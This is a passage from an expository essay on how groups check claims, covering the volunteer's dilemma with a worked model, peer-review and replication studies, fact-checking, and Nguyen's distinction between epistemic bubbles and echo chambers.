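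Some of his other proposals are for institutions. He suggests that health authorities that want people's trust should first show that they value those people's welfare. He also suggests finding messengers who share an audience's values, such as evangelical pastors who accept evolution or chief executives who want action on climate change. Using such messengers may spread true beliefs without making anyone better at verifying claims or choosing sources, because a congregation that believes its pastor about evolution might believe him just as readily if he denied it.

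### Dividing the work

A group might be able to check what no individual can. A student who spends an hour a day checking can test 365 of the 7,300 claims she hears in a year. Twenty students who hear the same claims could divide them up and test them all. This can expose false claims that a student working alone would not have had time to test, but each student would still have verified only 5% of the claims herself and would take the other 95% on her classmates' word.

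Dividing the work fails if everyone assumes that someone else has done it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that checking a claim costs a person c in effort, that each person can expect to lose v if nobody checks, and that n people decide separately. If they all weigh effort against risk in the same way, each is equally happy to check or not when the effort equals the expected loss from leaving it to the others. If q is the chance that a given person doesn't check, then

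$$c = v\,q^{\,n-1} \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{nobody checks}) = q^{\,n} = \left(\frac{c}{v}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

The table shows the result when the loss is ten times the effort.

| People who could check | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

In this model, adding potential checkers makes it more likely that nobody checks. A simple remedy is to assign the checking to particular people, as the twenty students did and as scientific journals do when they ask researchers to review a paper.

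### What reviewers and replications catch

Levy calls peer review a flawed check that exposes work to people with different skills and biases. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and her colleagues put nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who found an average of about 2.6. A short training course helped only slightly. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 64% of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

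Reviewers also rarely repeat the work. They can notice that a trial on athletes is weak evidence about other adults, but they usually have to trust that the trial took place as described. To check this, someone has to repeat the experiment.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. In 2018 Colin Camerer and his colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the same direction for 13 (62%). A project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments and by 2021 had completed 50. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a repeat from the paper alone.

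A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false, since a second study can miss a real effect by chance. The rates also come from selected papers in a few fields, so they don't measure the reliability of science in general. Engineers and students have tested the physics in an introductory textbook many times, while a new psychology result may rest on one experiment. Passing peer review often didn't mean that a finding would replicate. Researchers who bet on the results of the 2018 project before it began predicted them quite well, so insiders had useful doubts that journal readers couldn't see.

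Reporters and fact-checkers also check claims for many readers, but they can't check everything, and Aslett and colleagues note that most false stories are never fact-checked. When someone does check a story, a second checker adds little if they rely on the first.

### Communities that expect criticism

People may also reject the results of good checks. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers in his paper *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In a bubble, people don't hear outside views, perhaps because all their friends read the same newspaper. In an echo chamber, they may hear outside views constantly but have learned to distrust everyone who holds them.

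A leader can make his followers distrust outside critics by predicting their criticism. If he tells his followers that corrupt scientists will deny his claims, they may not count a denial as evidence against him, because they expected it whether he was right or wrong. They may even trust him more because his prediction came true. Followers who believe the scientists are corrupt have a consistent reason to ignore them, so an outsider who offers more evidence may only confirm what the leader said about outsiders.

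Lateral reading can help a student out of a bubble, since she finds views she hadn't met when she leaves the page. In an echo chamber, she would find the same critics but dismiss them. Nguyen thinks that to escape she would have to suspend most of her beliefs and start again, trusting everyone equally at first. Few people would do this without help. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a rising figure in the American white nationalist movement and left it after a Jewish fellow student's invitations to a series of Shabbat dinners. Levy similarly says that teachers can't just tell distrustful students to trust them, and should begin by being trustworthy and showing some trust themselves.

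A learner who is willing to trust outsiders may still not know which of them check carefully. A journal that withdraws ten papers a year may publish more bad work than one that withdraws none, or it may look harder for mistakes. Researchers can tell which is true by planting errors in papers, as Schroter and her colleagues did, but most learners would have to accept the results without checking them.

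Learners can start by checking a source on subjects they know. A nurse can compare a newspaper's stories about her hospital with what happened on her ward, and see whether the editors print a correction when she points out a mistake. The paper's record on these stories is weaker evidence about its foreign news, which may come from other reporters or an agency.
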